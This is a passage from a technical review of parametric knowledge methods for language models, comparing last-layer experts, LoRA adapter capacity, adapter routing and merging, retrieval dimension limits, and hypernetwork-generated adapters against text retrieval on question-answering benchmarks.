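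In the last layer, however, every cached key and value stays valid whichever experts are on. The layer's attention part finishes before its feed-forward part begins, and the feed-forward output is used only to predict the next token, so no attention layer depends on it.

Yue and colleagues compared placing experts in only the last layer with placing them in the last quarter, half or three quarters of the layers, or in all of them. The last layer alone did best in seven of eight tests. But the other versions kept using outdated caches, so the comparison does not show that the last layer would still do best if the system recomputed the cache or kept the same experts throughout.

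### Results, and 300 questions

The table gives accuracy for StrategyQA and F1 scores for the other datasets. Scores before the slash are for Llama-3.2-1B, and those after it are for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The times are for the Llama model. FLARE is a form of text RAG that searches again whenever the model assigns a low probability to a token.

| Method | ComplexWebQuestions | HotpotQA | Quasar-T | StrategyQA | Seconds per question |
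|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RAG | 23.8 / 18.9 | 24.6 / 24.5 | 35.1 / 25.5 | 43.3 / 36.7 | 1.89 |
| FLARE | 31.5 / 18.1 | 13.0 / 17.2 | 21.9 / 22.4 | 53.7 / 25.0 | 9.26 |
| Parametric RAG with text | 32.8 / 30.5 | 14.3 / 15.8 | 25.1 / 23.1 | 56.0 / 58.3 | 1.36 |
| One LoRA adapter for all passages | 30.9 / 30.9 | 13.3 / 16.0 | 24.8 / 22.9 | 55.3 / 57.3 | 1.67 |
| DMoE | 34.8 / 32.9 | 25.5 / 23.8 | 36.6 / 28.0 | 56.7 / 61.3 | 2.67 |

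DMoE scores best in seven of the eight comparisons. It is much faster than FLARE, which cannot reuse its cache, but slower than basic RAG. The times are uncertain because, in a separate test of routers, Yue and colleagues report 5.6 to 8.5 seconds per question for what appears to be the same system.

The "test corpus size" of 300 stated for every benchmark is the number of test questions. The system searches a collection of 27,613 passages. With 300 questions, a score near 18% has a standard error of about 2 points, so several of DMoE's leads could be luck.

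Two of their own experiments suggest that the experts' facts contribute little. On HotpotQA with the Llama model, choosing experts at random gave the exact right answer to 17.7% of questions, and choosing them with BM25 gave it to 18.0%, a difference of one question. When they kept only 1% of the experts, scores on the four benchmarks changed by between −1.7 and +1.0 points. If the model were recalling facts from particular passages, both changes should have lowered the scores substantially.

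The gains may instead come from a general effect of the experts on the model's answers, or from retrieved passages in the prompt. Yue and colleagues do not say whether DMoE's prompt includes these passages. They also do not report a run with the same prompt and no experts, which would help show where the gains come from. Parametric RAG with text also scores surprisingly low on HotpotQA, where both earlier studies found that adding adapters to the text helped.

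### What an expert in the last layer cannot do

An expert in the last layer receives a token's vector after all the attention layers have finished. It can make "Ines" more probable as the next word if that vector already shows that the question is about Tarnholm's chief executive. But while the model computes a single token, the expert cannot pass the fact to earlier layers for use in a further step. Suppose the question is where Tarnholm's chief executive studied, and another report gives Falk's university. An adapter in an early layer could supply Falk's name, and later layers could use it to find the university.

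The model can work around this by writing down the first step. Once it has written "Tarnholm's chief executive is Ines Falk", every attention layer can attend to those words. BM25 can also use the name to find Falk's expert if the entropy exceeds the threshold again. Yue and colleagues' prompt for HotpotQA includes worked examples that spell out each step, which may help DMoE do this. The method is less suited to direct answers and to comparisons across many reports, because the model would have to write out every fact before using it.

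Restricting an expert to the last layer may matter less for a single fact. Tang and colleagues found that Parametric RAG's adapters, which sit in every layer, changed the model's predictions mainly in the late layers. But Choe and colleagues found in experiments on Llama models that the feed-forward parts of the early layers mattered most for recalling facts about a subject, and an expert in the last layer cannot affect those parts.

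## Limits of adapter storage, routing and merging

Back, Lee and colleagues at KAIST and Samsung SDS (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, tested where in a model an adapter stores facts best. They trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on artificial facts. Adapters in the first 16 layers generally retained more than those in the last 16, and adapters in the feed-forward parts always did better than those in the attention parts. This counts against putting experts only in the last layer, as DMoE does to keep its cache valid. Most of the study concerns other limits: how much an adapter can hold, how often a router picks the right one, and how much knowledge the model loses when it uses several at once.

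### How much one adapter can hold

Back and colleagues tested adapters on two kinds of artificial facts. PhoneBook pairs invented names with phone numbers, and only exact answers count as correct. CounterFact contradicts what the model has already learned, for instance by placing Paris in Italy, which resembles replacing Aalders with Falk. They varied the adapter rank from 2 to 1,024 and the amount of text from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Adapters with higher ranks stored more. At each rank, accuracy held up until the text reached a certain length, then fell sharply. This length was shorter at low ranks.

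They also measured efficiency, by dividing the most text an adapter could hold at a set accuracy by its number of parameters. Efficiency peaked at low ranks, such as 4. However, the design of the test guaranteed some of the decline at high ranks, because no test used more than 20,000 tokens. A rank-1,024 adapter has 256 times as many parameters as a rank-4 one, so if the rank-4 adapter holds 1,000 tokens, the larger one must hold 256,000 to be equally efficient.

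Token count is also a poor measure of how much information an adapter holds. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, counted bits instead. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, in which each person has a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A birth date with 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits to specify. The random details of one person come to about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. They used the model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

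Models of many sizes, trained on many kinds of data, stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. Storing the finished model's weights at 8 bits each did not reduce this capacity, but storing them at 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was irrelevant, capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold at 100 presentations. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two.

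Adapters seem to have a similar capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter on a small model, and between 2.0 and 2.5 on Qwen2.5. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-16 adapter on all the matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 MB. For the same number of parameters, adapters in the feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as those in the attention layers, and more than four times as much on the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

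By this standard, Back and colleagues' adapters failed when they had used very little of their capacity. A ten-digit phone number takes 33 bits. At roughly 27 tokens per entry, 20,000 tokens of PhoneBook contain about 740 numbers, or 25,000 bits. Even a rank-2 adapter on all of Llama's matrices has 5.2 million parameters, which can hold about 10 million bits.

The PhoneBook adapters were probably undertrained. Each was trained for 1,500 steps, with eight examples per step. If each example was one entry, each of the 740 numbers appeared about 16 times, far fewer than the 100 or 1,000 presentations in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Tarnholm's report would fit easily into a small adapter, but the analysts would have to present the company's revenue many times, in many wordings, before the model could recall it reliably.

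### From 1 to 99 documents

Figuerola Hurtado found similar results with real documents in about 100 experiments. On a single document, a rank-32 adapter answered 86 to 98% of questions correctly closed-book. The table gives the results for larger collections.

| Documents | Rank | Learning rate | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64 | 0.00004 | 71.1% |
| 50 | 64 | 0.00004 | 50.0% |
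| 50 | 128 | 0.00004 | 64.0% |
| 99 | 128 | 0.00004 | 55.2% |
| 99 | 256 | 0.00004 | 46.7% |
| 99 | 256 | 0.00002 | 61.6% |

Each time the collection doubled, doubling the adapter's rank recovered much of the lost accuracy. Rank 256 lowered accuracy at first because the learning rate was too high for the larger adapter. Figuerola Hurtado had suspected that the program was cutting off long documents, but a count showed that it had cut none of the training questions.

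These adapters also had ample capacity in theory. The test for 15 documents had 2,009 questions, two for each fact, so it covered at most about 1,000 facts. Even at 100 bits per fact, that is 100,000 bits, while the rank-64 adapter has 103 million parameters. Although the adapter also trained on the documents' full text, which contains much more than these facts, the gap is so wide that a higher rank may have helped mainly by making the facts easier to learn.

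Better training questions helped more than any change of rank. With 15 documents, shortening the answers to one to six words and removing trivia raised the overall score from 57.7% to 85.7%. This score includes questions about facts the adapter was not trained on, which it should decline to answer. Rewriting the questions for 51 of the 99 documents in the same way raised accuracy on facts it was trained on from 61.6% to 68.4%. But the test questions cover the same facts as the training questions, so removing trivia probably also made the test easier.

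Back and colleagues found a similar benefit on PaperQA, their set of 450 questions about the introductions of 15 recent research papers. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 10. An adapter for Llama scored 3.2 after training on the introduction alone, 5.9 after training on 40 questions and answers about it, and 6.8 after training on the introduction, questions, summaries and rewritten versions together. The introductions average only 947 tokens, so lack of space in the adapter cannot explain the low first score.

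In Figuerola Hurtado's comparison, the adapter scored 84% and BM25 retrieval scored 59%, but this result depends heavily on the scoring rule. The program accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer, was part of it, or shared enough words with it. The adapter had been trained to give short answers, and trained on each tested fact in eight other wordings. The unadapted model that read the retrieved passages had neither kind of training. Even when given the right passage every time, it scored only 65.6%, so perfect search would have closed less than 7 points of the 25-point gap. Figuerola Hurtado calls the retrieval score a lower bound on that system's knowledge and proposes having a language model judge the answers, which would be fairer.

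### Many small adapters with a perfect router

If one adapter fills up, or at least learns too slowly, one remedy is to divide the facts among several. Back and colleagues compared three ways of answering from a 64,000-token PhoneBook: putting all of it in the prompt, training one rank-32 adapter on all of it, and training eight rank-4 adapters on an eighth of it each. The eight small adapters together have as many parameters as the large one. With oracle routing, they kept high accuracy, while the other two methods did much worse.

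The small adapters may have done better because they had more training. Back and colleagues list the same 1,500 steps for this experiment as for the earlier ones. If each adapter was trained for 1,500 steps, each phone number appeared about 40 times in a small adapter's training but only about 5 times in the large one's. A fair test would have given the large adapter eight times as many steps. Separate adapters still have an advantage for a daily feed, because the analysts can train Tuesday's without changing Monday's.

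Routing errors can outweigh the benefit of training separate adapters. On PaperQA, Back and colleagues trained one adapter for each paper and picked one by comparing embeddings of the question and the papers. This scored well below oracle routing, which always picks the right adapter, and also below a single adapter trained on all 15 papers.

However, PaperQA makes routing unusually hard. The instructions for writing its questions suggest forms such as "What is the core problem the authors aim to solve?", which fits all 15 papers, so no router could identify the intended paper. Hardalov and colleagues left QASPER out of their comparison with RAG for the same reason. A question about Tarnholm's chief executive at least names the company, although it may match both the old and the new report.

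### Routers that use only the weights

Some routers need neither the documents nor any training of their own. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (Ostapenko, Su et al., 2024) describes one called Arrow, which represents each adapter by a unit vector v, the direction of input to which the adapter responds most strongly. For a token's vector x, Arrow selects the adapters with the highest |v·x|, separately in each layer. LAG's first step is a variant that also accounts for the strength of the response.

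*SpectR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) replaces the single direction with all r directions of a rank-r adapter. The score is the length of x's projection onto the space these directions span. LAG's second step uses the same score but weights each direction by its strength.

Fleshman and Van Durme tested Arrow and SpectR on adapters for nine tasks, such as sorting news by topic and recognizing paraphrases. Averaged over four models, the right adapter was among Arrow's top four for 48 to 50% of tokens and among SpectR's for 52 to 55%. Choosing four of the nine at random would include it 44% of the time. A perfect score is unrealistic because many tokens, such as "the", contain no information about the task. SpectR did well on unusual tasks but worse than chance on some that resemble others, which suggests it may choose poorly among adapters trained on 200 similar companies' reports.

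Researchers have also tested newer routers on tasks. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) chooses among 48 task adapters, and *LoRAWeaver* (2026) compares an adapter's response to the question with a stored example of its usual response. Back and colleagues, however, tested routing on facts by splitting long documents into chunks and giving each chunk its own adapter. They used questions about long stories from NarrativeQA, scoring answers by word overlap with the reference answer, and multiple-choice questions about articles from QuALITY. Each router chose either a single adapter or three that the system then merged.

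| Router | NarrativeQA, one adapter | NarrativeQA, three | QuALITY, one adapter | QuALITY, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 21.9 | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.4 |
| SpectR | 19.4 | 21.3 | 35.6 | 42.1 |
| LAG | 18.3 | 21.3 | 36.3 | 41.7 |
| Text embeddings | 19.1 | 21.2 | 37.8 | 42.4 |

Routers that inspected the adapters' weights did no better overall than routers that searched the text. On QuALITY, merging three adapters improved results with every router, presumably because the three were more likely to include the adapter for the right chunk.

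### What one vector per item can select

Embedding search has a mathematical limit, which Back and colleagues mention as a possible reason for their routing losses. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a store of n items, each with a key of length 1 and d entries. The system turns a question into a query vector of length 1 and returns the k items whose keys have the highest dot products with it. Suppose that for every possible set of k items there is some query for which each item in the set scores at least 2γ higher than each item outside it. Then

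C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, or d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k items and γ is the margin. If there are more sets than the right-hand side allows, no query can retrieve some of them by that margin, however well someone has trained the embedding model.

The proof, slightly rearranged, takes four steps:

1. Take two different sets, S and T, with an item i that is only in S and an item j that is only in T. Let t be the distance between the queries for S and T.
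2. For the first query, i scores at least 2γ higher than j. For the second, j scores at least 2γ higher than i. The difference between their scores therefore changes by at least 4γ.
3. Keys have length 1, so moving the query by t changes each score by at most t. The difference changes by at most 2t, and t is therefore at least 2γ.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around every query. The balls do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows as the radius to the power d, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ balls.

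The proof applies to any kind of item, including text passages, adapters, cartridges and experts, as long as the system compares one query vector with one key per item. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the keys are the columns of the router's matrix. If the keys differ in length, the bound still holds with γ measured relative to the longest. It also holds for Arrow and SpectR, because their scores change by at most t when the query moves by t. Replacing text with modules therefore does not avoid the limit. A router that chooses again for every token in every layer makes many selections per question, and the bound applies to each one separately.

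The limit is very loose for small selections. With a margin of 0.1 and a million items, retrieving every pair requires at least 12 dimensions, and retrieving every set of ten requires at least 52. Embedding models typically have about a thousand. The minimum for choosing one of PaperQA's 15 adapters is only two dimensions, so the theorem cannot explain Back and colleagues' losses.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the required dimension grows slowly with the size of the store. For sets of k items from a store of n, the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k), so a margin of 0.1 is impossible in any number of dimensions once sets have more than about 25 items. A number of dimensions proportional to k·log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient to get close to the largest possible margin. If any margin above zero is acceptable,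 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a store of any size, although the margin may then be too small for practical use.

Real embedding models fail long before they reach these limits. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short texts about what invented people like, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct texts. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct texts in their first 100 results. In a version with only 46 texts, every embedding model put fewer than 60% of the correct texts in its first two results, although 12-dimensional vectors trained directly on the test solved it.

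BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full collection because it matches words, which is like using vectors with one entry per word in the vocabulary. When the small version used synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 texts together, answered every question correctly. The analysts could use either method with a store of modules if they keep the source texts, but not if they keep only the modules' weights, because both methods need text.

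### How two adapters become one

When routing is uncertain, the system can load several candidate adapters and merge them. For example, two rank-1 adapters for a 2 × 2 matrix might have B₁ = (4, 2)ᵀ, A₁ = (1, 0) and B₂ = (−3, 4)ᵀ, A₂ = (1, 0.5). The table shows the change each adapter makes to the four weights, then the results of merging the adapters in four ways.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
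|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adapter, B₁A₁ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second adapter, B₂A₂ | −3 | −1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Concatenation | 1 | −1.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Scaled concatenation | 0.5 | −0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| Linear averaging | 0.5 | 0.125 | 3 | 0.75 |
| TIES | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Concatenation puts B₁ and B₂ side by side and stacks A₁ on A₂. The product of the two combined matrices is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, the sum of the adapters' changes. Merging N adapters this way can therefore make a change up to N times too large. Dividing every matrix by √N beforehand turns the sum into an average.

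Linear averaging, as Back and colleagues use it, averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately:

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The last two terms combine half of one adapter with half of the other, although these halves were not trained together. In the example, these terms turn the change in the top right weight from negative to positive. Poly-PRAG mixes its adapters in the same way but trains them together, so it can learn to use these terms.

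*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, a method that deals with changes that cancel each other out. TIES first sets the smallest changes in each adapter to zero. In the example, keeping the largest two of four changes leaves 4 and 2 in the first adapter and −3 and 4 in the second. TIES then adds up the remaining changes to each weight to choose a sign. The top left weight gets a positive sign because 4 − 3 is positive. Finally, TIES averages only the changes that have the chosen sign. This drops the −3, so the merged change is 4 for the top left weight and (2 + 4)/2 = 3 for the bottom left.

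Yadav and colleagues developed TIES to merge models trained on different tasks. Keeping only the largest 20% of each model's changes to the weights did not hurt performance on those tasks, but the changes conflicted in sign more often as more models were merged. TIES did better than other ways of merging but fell well short of using separate models. With the larger of two T5 models, the separate models averaged 88.8%, TIES 76.9% and simple averaging 59.6%.

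Such a choice may harm facts more than skills. If one adapter makes "Aalders" more probable and another makes "Falk" more probable, TIES favours whichever adapter changes a weight more, regardless of which report is newer.

### What merging costs

On PaperQA, Back and colleagues merged the adapters of the three papers that best matched each question. TIES did best, with linear averaging close behind. Plain concatenation did terribly, but scaling it raised it to about the level of linear averaging. DARE, which removes changes at random and enlarges the rest, also did badly, possibly because it deletes parts of facts. Merging with TIES was better than using only the best-matching paper's adapter, but it only brought the 15 separate adapters to about the level of one adapter trained on all the papers.

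A further experiment separated the effect of merging from routing errors by merging one to five adapters, using only those for the papers that the test questions came from. Quality fell steadily with each adapter added. A question about every company that changed its chief executive this week might require merging a dozen adapters.

The choice of formula may matter less than these results suggest. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) merged the adapters of five retrieved documents on Qwen3-8B. Averaging, concatenation, TIES and DARE all scored within about one point of each other on every dataset, and the paper concludes that none of these methods combines independently trained adapters well. Its results for concatenation and DARE disagree with those of Back and colleagues, which could come from differences in how the two studies scaled the merged changes. Even a single adapter did much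 worse than the document itself. With Google's Gemma-3-12B, the right document's adapter scored 50.8, compared with 68.9 when the document was in the prompt.

Separately trained prefixes interfere with each other too, but text in a prompt is less risky than an adapter. *FCPRAG* (2026) points out that a model can give little attention to an unhelpful passage, whereas an adapter with too much weight changes the model itself in a way that a prompt can't easily undo. A faulty adapter can therefore reduce accuracy well beyond its own subject. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four skill adapters for Llama-3.1-8B one after another. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on school mathematics problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on programming problems. When the set included one defective adapter, the loss on the mathematics problems doubled to 21.7 points. The analysts would have to test each day's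 adapters before adding them to the store.

### Long documents, with and without the text

Back and colleagues' fullest comparison of adapters with text used 40 NarrativeQA stories of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens and 115 QuALITY articles. For every system, each question was already matched to its document, so routing and retrieval only had to find the right part of it. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B before the slash and for Qwen3-8B after it.

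| Method | NarrativeQA (word overlap) | QuALITY (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 13.1 / 16.4 | 32.0 / 26.1 |
| One adapter for the document | 27.1 / 25.8 | 42.4 / 44.1 |
| Adapter for the best chunk | 20.0 / 19.1 | 37.8 / 39.5 |
| Adapters for three chunks, merged | 22.4 / 21.2 | 42.4 / 46.3 |
| Text RAG | 29.2 / 31.2 | 63.8 / 64.5 |
| Full document in the prompt | 33.8 / 35.2 | 70.2 / 72.9 |
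| Three merged adapters and RAG | 35.6 / 37.6 | 60.3 / 64.3 |
| Three merged adapters and full document | 38.8 / 37.2 | 69.2 / 76.3 |

Without the text in the prompt, adapters helped but did worse than RAG on NarrativeQA and, by about 20 points, on QuALITY. Splitting a story among several adapters lowered scores on NarrativeQA, where many answers depend on events in different parts of the story. On QuALITY, where the evidence for an answer is usually in one place, three merged adapters did as well as or slightly better than one adapter for the whole article.

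Back and colleagues conclude that adapters work best alongside text. The results for these two models support this on NarrativeQA but much less on QuALITY, where adding merged adapters to RAG slightly lowered both scores. As with Parametric RAG's F1 scores, the gains on NarrativeQA may partly reflect the phrasing of the answers, which multiple-choice questions do not reward. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B is an exception, since merged adapters raised its QuALITY score from 43.4% to 55.0% with RAG and from 46.8% to 56.5% with the full text. (The published QuALITY scores for one adapter combined with RAG are identical to those for the adapter alone in all four models tested, which looks like a copying error.)

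For 30 questions about one story, the system with several adapters took less total time than the one that read the full story for each question, provided that all the adapters were already in GPU memory. That comparison leaves out the time spent training the adapters. The time saved over 30 questions might make up for the training time, but most reports in the analysts' feed would get far fewer questions.

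## Modules generated from a text in one pass

Training a separate module for each document takes computation every time a document arrives. A hypernetwork moves most of this cost to the start, because its developers train it only once, on a large number of texts. For a new text c, a hypernetwork H_φ with weights φ then outputs the module

ΔW = H_φ(c).

Computing it takes one forward pass, with no training on c itself.

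Generation makes a new module instead of selecting one from a store, but the system must still determine which document a question needs. The analysts could generate an adapter from Tuesday's announcement as soon as it arrives, but they would need a router to find it. They could also generate an adapter from the top search result for each question, as with DyPRAG, but they would still need the original text and a search that finds the right report. Merging every new document into one module would avoid having to choose a document, provided the merged module retains the facts.

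### Memory of Amortized Contexts

An early scheme for streams combined generation with a learned way of using the store. Tack, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Online Adaptation of Language Models with a Memory of Amortized Contexts*, call it MAC. It works in four steps:

1. A modified version of Google's T5 model reads each new document, of up to 512 tokens, and outputs a short prefix for a frozen language model.
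2. The prefix goes into a memory bank.
3. When a question arrives, a smaller network turns it into vectors. These attend to every prefix in the bank, and the result is one new prefix for this question.
4. The language model answers with that prefix and without the documents.

Training adjusts all three added networks together, so that the language model gives the right answers to questions about the training documents.

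In the main test, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was updated with 1,665 documents and then answered questions about them. On StreamingQA, it reached an F1 score of 21.8 with MAC, compared with 19.0 with the best fine-tuning method. Models also forgot less with MAC. After 1,400 more documents, GPT2-XL kept 96.2% of its score on the first 200 with MAC, compared with 70.8% with CaMeLS, a fine-tuning method that learns which words to emphasize.

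The scores were low, however. On the ArchivalQA questions, Llama 2 scored 23.9 with MAC alone and 71.8 with five passages retrieved by BM25 in its prompt. Using both raised the score to 74.9. MAC was therefore a useful addition to text retrieval but far from a substitute for it.

The bank of prefixes also grows as more documents arrive. When Tack and colleagues limited it to 1,250 prefixes, averaging the two most similar ones preserved accuracy fairly well. In the Tarnholm feed, the two most similar prefixes might well be the ones for Aalders and Falk.

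### Doc-to-LoRA

Later systems generate LoRA adapters. Chen, Fang and colleagues presented one of them, Generative Adapter, in 2025. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, developed another at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, mainly for Google's Gemma-2-2B. It has three steps:

1. The frozen language model reads the document, and a program saves the vectors of all the tokens as they enter each layer.
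2. For each layer, eight learned query vectors attend to the saved vectors. This produces eight new vectors, called latents, however long the document is.
3. An output network turns each latent into one row of A and one column of B. The eight latents together give a rank-8 adapter for one feed-forward matrix in that layer.

For Gemma-2-2B, the adapters for all 26 layers have about 2.4 million parameters, or 4.8 MB.

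The training objective is nearly the same as for a cartridge, except that the student has the generated adapter instead. For a document c, a question x and the teacher's own answer y, training minimizes the average of

D( p(y | x, c) ‖ p_{H_φ(c)}(y | x) ),

where D is the KL divergence. Cartridge training adjusts the entries for one document, whereas this training adjusts φ over 3.2 million texts, most of them web pages with ten generated questions each. In a later conference presentation, Charakorn and colleagues give a figure of 20 million texts.

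Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens, uses a hypernetwork to generate an adapter for each, and concatenates the adapters, so the combined rank grows with the document's length. Charakorn and colleagues tested this by hiding a sentence with a four-digit number in irrelevant text. A version trained only on texts of up to 256 tokens recovered the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times Gemma's context limit. But training used the same question as the test, so the hypernetwork could learn to store that one number and ignore everything else. This is much easier than storing a company report without knowing what questions will be asked about it.

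### SHINE

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, generate larger adapters, for Qwen3-8B:

1. A program appends 148 learned vectors to the text. The language model, with an extra adapter that helps it read for this purpose, processes the whole sequence, and the program saves the vectors at those 148 positions in every layer.
2. A small Transformer with four layers exchanges information among the saved vectors, alternately between layers and between positions.
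3. The program cuts the resulting numbers into the matrices A and B for every attention and feed-forward matrix.

The number 148 comes from the size of the adapters. At rank 8, the adapters for one layer of Qwen3-8B have 606,208 parameters, which equals 148 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

In Doc-to-LoRA, the adapter for a layer depends only on what the language model has computed before that layer. SHINE's second step also lets information from late layers affect the adapters for early ones. (A newer system, CLIK, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) introduces, likewise generates the weights for all layers together.)

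Training has two main stages. The first uses 6 billion tokens of text. In this stage, the language model has to reproduce a text from the adapter alone, or complete it when the hypernetwork has read only the first 70 to 90%. In the second stage, the model has to give the reference answers to questions about a text.

The standard version reads at most 1,150 tokens. SHINE-R, a version for longer texts, reads one chunk at a time and generates two adapters from each. One changes how the hypernetwork reads later chunks. SHINE-R stores the other, and concatenates all the stored adapters at the end.

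### Closed-book answers compared with the text

The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-8B. The last two rows concern long documents and use SHINE-R.

| Questions | No text | Generated adapter | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, one Wikipedia paragraph | 22.0 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| SQuAD, 1,000 tokens with other paragraphs | 22.0 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 60.2 | 48.7 |
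| MS MARCO v1 | 19.6 | 40.7 | 34.2 |
| QASPER | 14.0 | 20.1 | 42.4 |
| MultiFieldQA | 11.7 | 22.0 | 49.7 |

An adapter generated from a single paragraph gives much of the benefit of having the text in the prompt, and generating it takes only 0.3 seconds. The adapter scored higher than the model given the text on 2WikiMultihopQA and MS MARCO, probably because F1 is higher for short answers like the reference ones, and Liu and colleagues had trained SHINE, but not the other model, to give such answers.

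The first two rows are more worrying for a feed of reports. When other paragraphs surrounded the right one, the score with the adapter fell 19 points and the score with the text fell less than 2, although 1,000 tokens is within SHINE's normal limit. On the long documents, the adapter gave only about a fifth to a quarter of the improvement that the text gave.

Doc-to-LoRA shows a similar pattern. With it, Gemma-2-2B reached 82.5% of its score with the text itself on SQuAD, but only about half on the long documents of MultiFieldQA and QASPER. It also reached 86% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but models can answer some of those questions from their training alone. At 3,800 tokens, Tarnholm's report is closer in length to QASPER's research papers than to a SQuAD paragraph.

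Learned answer formats do not seem to explain Doc-to-LoRA's result on SQuAD. Its score stayed about the same, at 83.8% of the score obtained with the text itself, when all the question-answering benchmarks were removed from its training. On Mistral 7B, Doc-to-LoRA's answers contained 84% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 64% for Generative Adapter's. Generative Adapter still had the higher F1 score, 63 to 52, because its answers were shorter.

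Generating an adapter is much faster than training one. On 100 SQuAD examples, Doc-to-LoRA generated an adapter in less than a tenth of a second and reached 87% of the score the model gets with the text in its prompt. Training an adapter on 100 generated questions took more than ten minutes per example and reached 65%. Charakorn and colleagues expect that training on hundreds or thousands of questions would score higher than Doc-to-LoRA but take even longer.

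### Unrelated, changed and combined facts

A generated adapter can worsen answers to questions unrelated to its source text. Charakorn and colleagues gave the hypernetwork a chapter from an unrelated book and then asked SQuAD questions. The model scored 12.6 with the adapter and 17.5 with the chapter in the prompt instead. When the text was just "You are a useful assistant", the scores were 9.6 and 20.1. The likely cause is that every training question was about the text given to the hypernetwork. Charakorn and colleagues suggest adding unrelated questions to the training data, which is similar to the remedy that worked for cartridges.

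Replacing a fact is harder when the model has learned the old one well. *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) found that Doc-to-LoRA's accuracy fell to 46.4% when the document contradicted the facts the model had learned best. The adapter shifted the model towards the new answer by about the same amount for every document, but the model's bias towards the old answer grew with how often that fact appeared in its training data. It should therefore be easier to replace Aalders with Falk than to replace the name of a famous company's chief executive.

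Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning*, tested SHINE with three conflicting answers to the same question: the model's own, one in the adapter and one in the prompt. The model followed the prompt in 57% of cases, the adapter in 27% and its own knowledge in 9%. If a search put an outdated report in the prompt while the adapter held newer, conflicting information, the model would usually follow the outdated report.

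They also asked questions that require two facts. Suppose the adapter stores the fact that Tarnholm has moved its head office to Rotterdam, and the user asks which country the company is based in. The second fact, that Rotterdam is in the Netherlands, is already in the model's weights. In tests of this kind, the model gave the right final answer 0.25% of the time and the intermediate answer, here "Rotterdam", 97% of the time. When the first fact was in the prompt instead of the adapter, the model was right 83% of the time. When the first fact came from the model's own weights and the second from the adapter, it was right 3% of the time.

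A further test put two sets of facts of the same kind in the adapter, as a report might give the head offices of two companies. Each question had more than one step and named the subject of one set. The model gave the intermediate answer for the named subject in 48% of cases and for the other subject in 46%. It seems to have matched the kind of fact in the question but not the name. This confusion may be less common for single-step questions, such as where a company is based, but it is still a bad sign for a feed in which 200 companies report the same kinds of fact.

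### A model with 284 billion weights

These experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, generated adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion. Most of their hypernetwork is a shared part that works with any language model. Thin layers at each end fit it to a particular one. They trained the shared part on five models of 1 to 3 billion weights, then moved it to DeepSeek, which took about three more days of training on 64 GPUs. Reusing the shared part addresses the problem that an adapter or hypernetwork made for one model normally has to be replaced when its owner changes to another.

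The Internalizer splits a document into chunks of up to 512 tokens and generates a rank-16 adapter for each. It then concatenates these adapters with one more block that is the same for every document. The only training task was to reproduce the document word for word. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted an average of 84.9% of tokens correctly with the adapter and 63.4% without it, across five lengths and three sets of documents.

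The test is teacher-forced, meaning the model always receives the true text before the token it must predict. To test the figure in "Tarnholm reported first-quarter revenue of 410 million euros", the program supplies the document up to "revenue of" and checks whether "410" is the most probable next token. If the prediction is wrong, the program still supplies the right token and continues. Devine and colleagues describe the prompt as containing only a three-word instruction, but when the model predicts "410", it has also received every earlier word of the document.

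The gap of 21.5 points is good evidence that the adapters carry information from the documents, since the model without an adapter sees the same earlier words. But much of any text is easy to predict, and Devine and colleagues list names and numbers among the hardest tokens. They report no separate score for these, so the 15% of tokens that the model got wrong may include many of the facts the analysts want. The score also doesn't show that the model could write out the document unaided, because one wrong word could lead to errors in the words that follow. Even if errors were independent, the model would get a 20-token sentence entirely right only 4% of the time.

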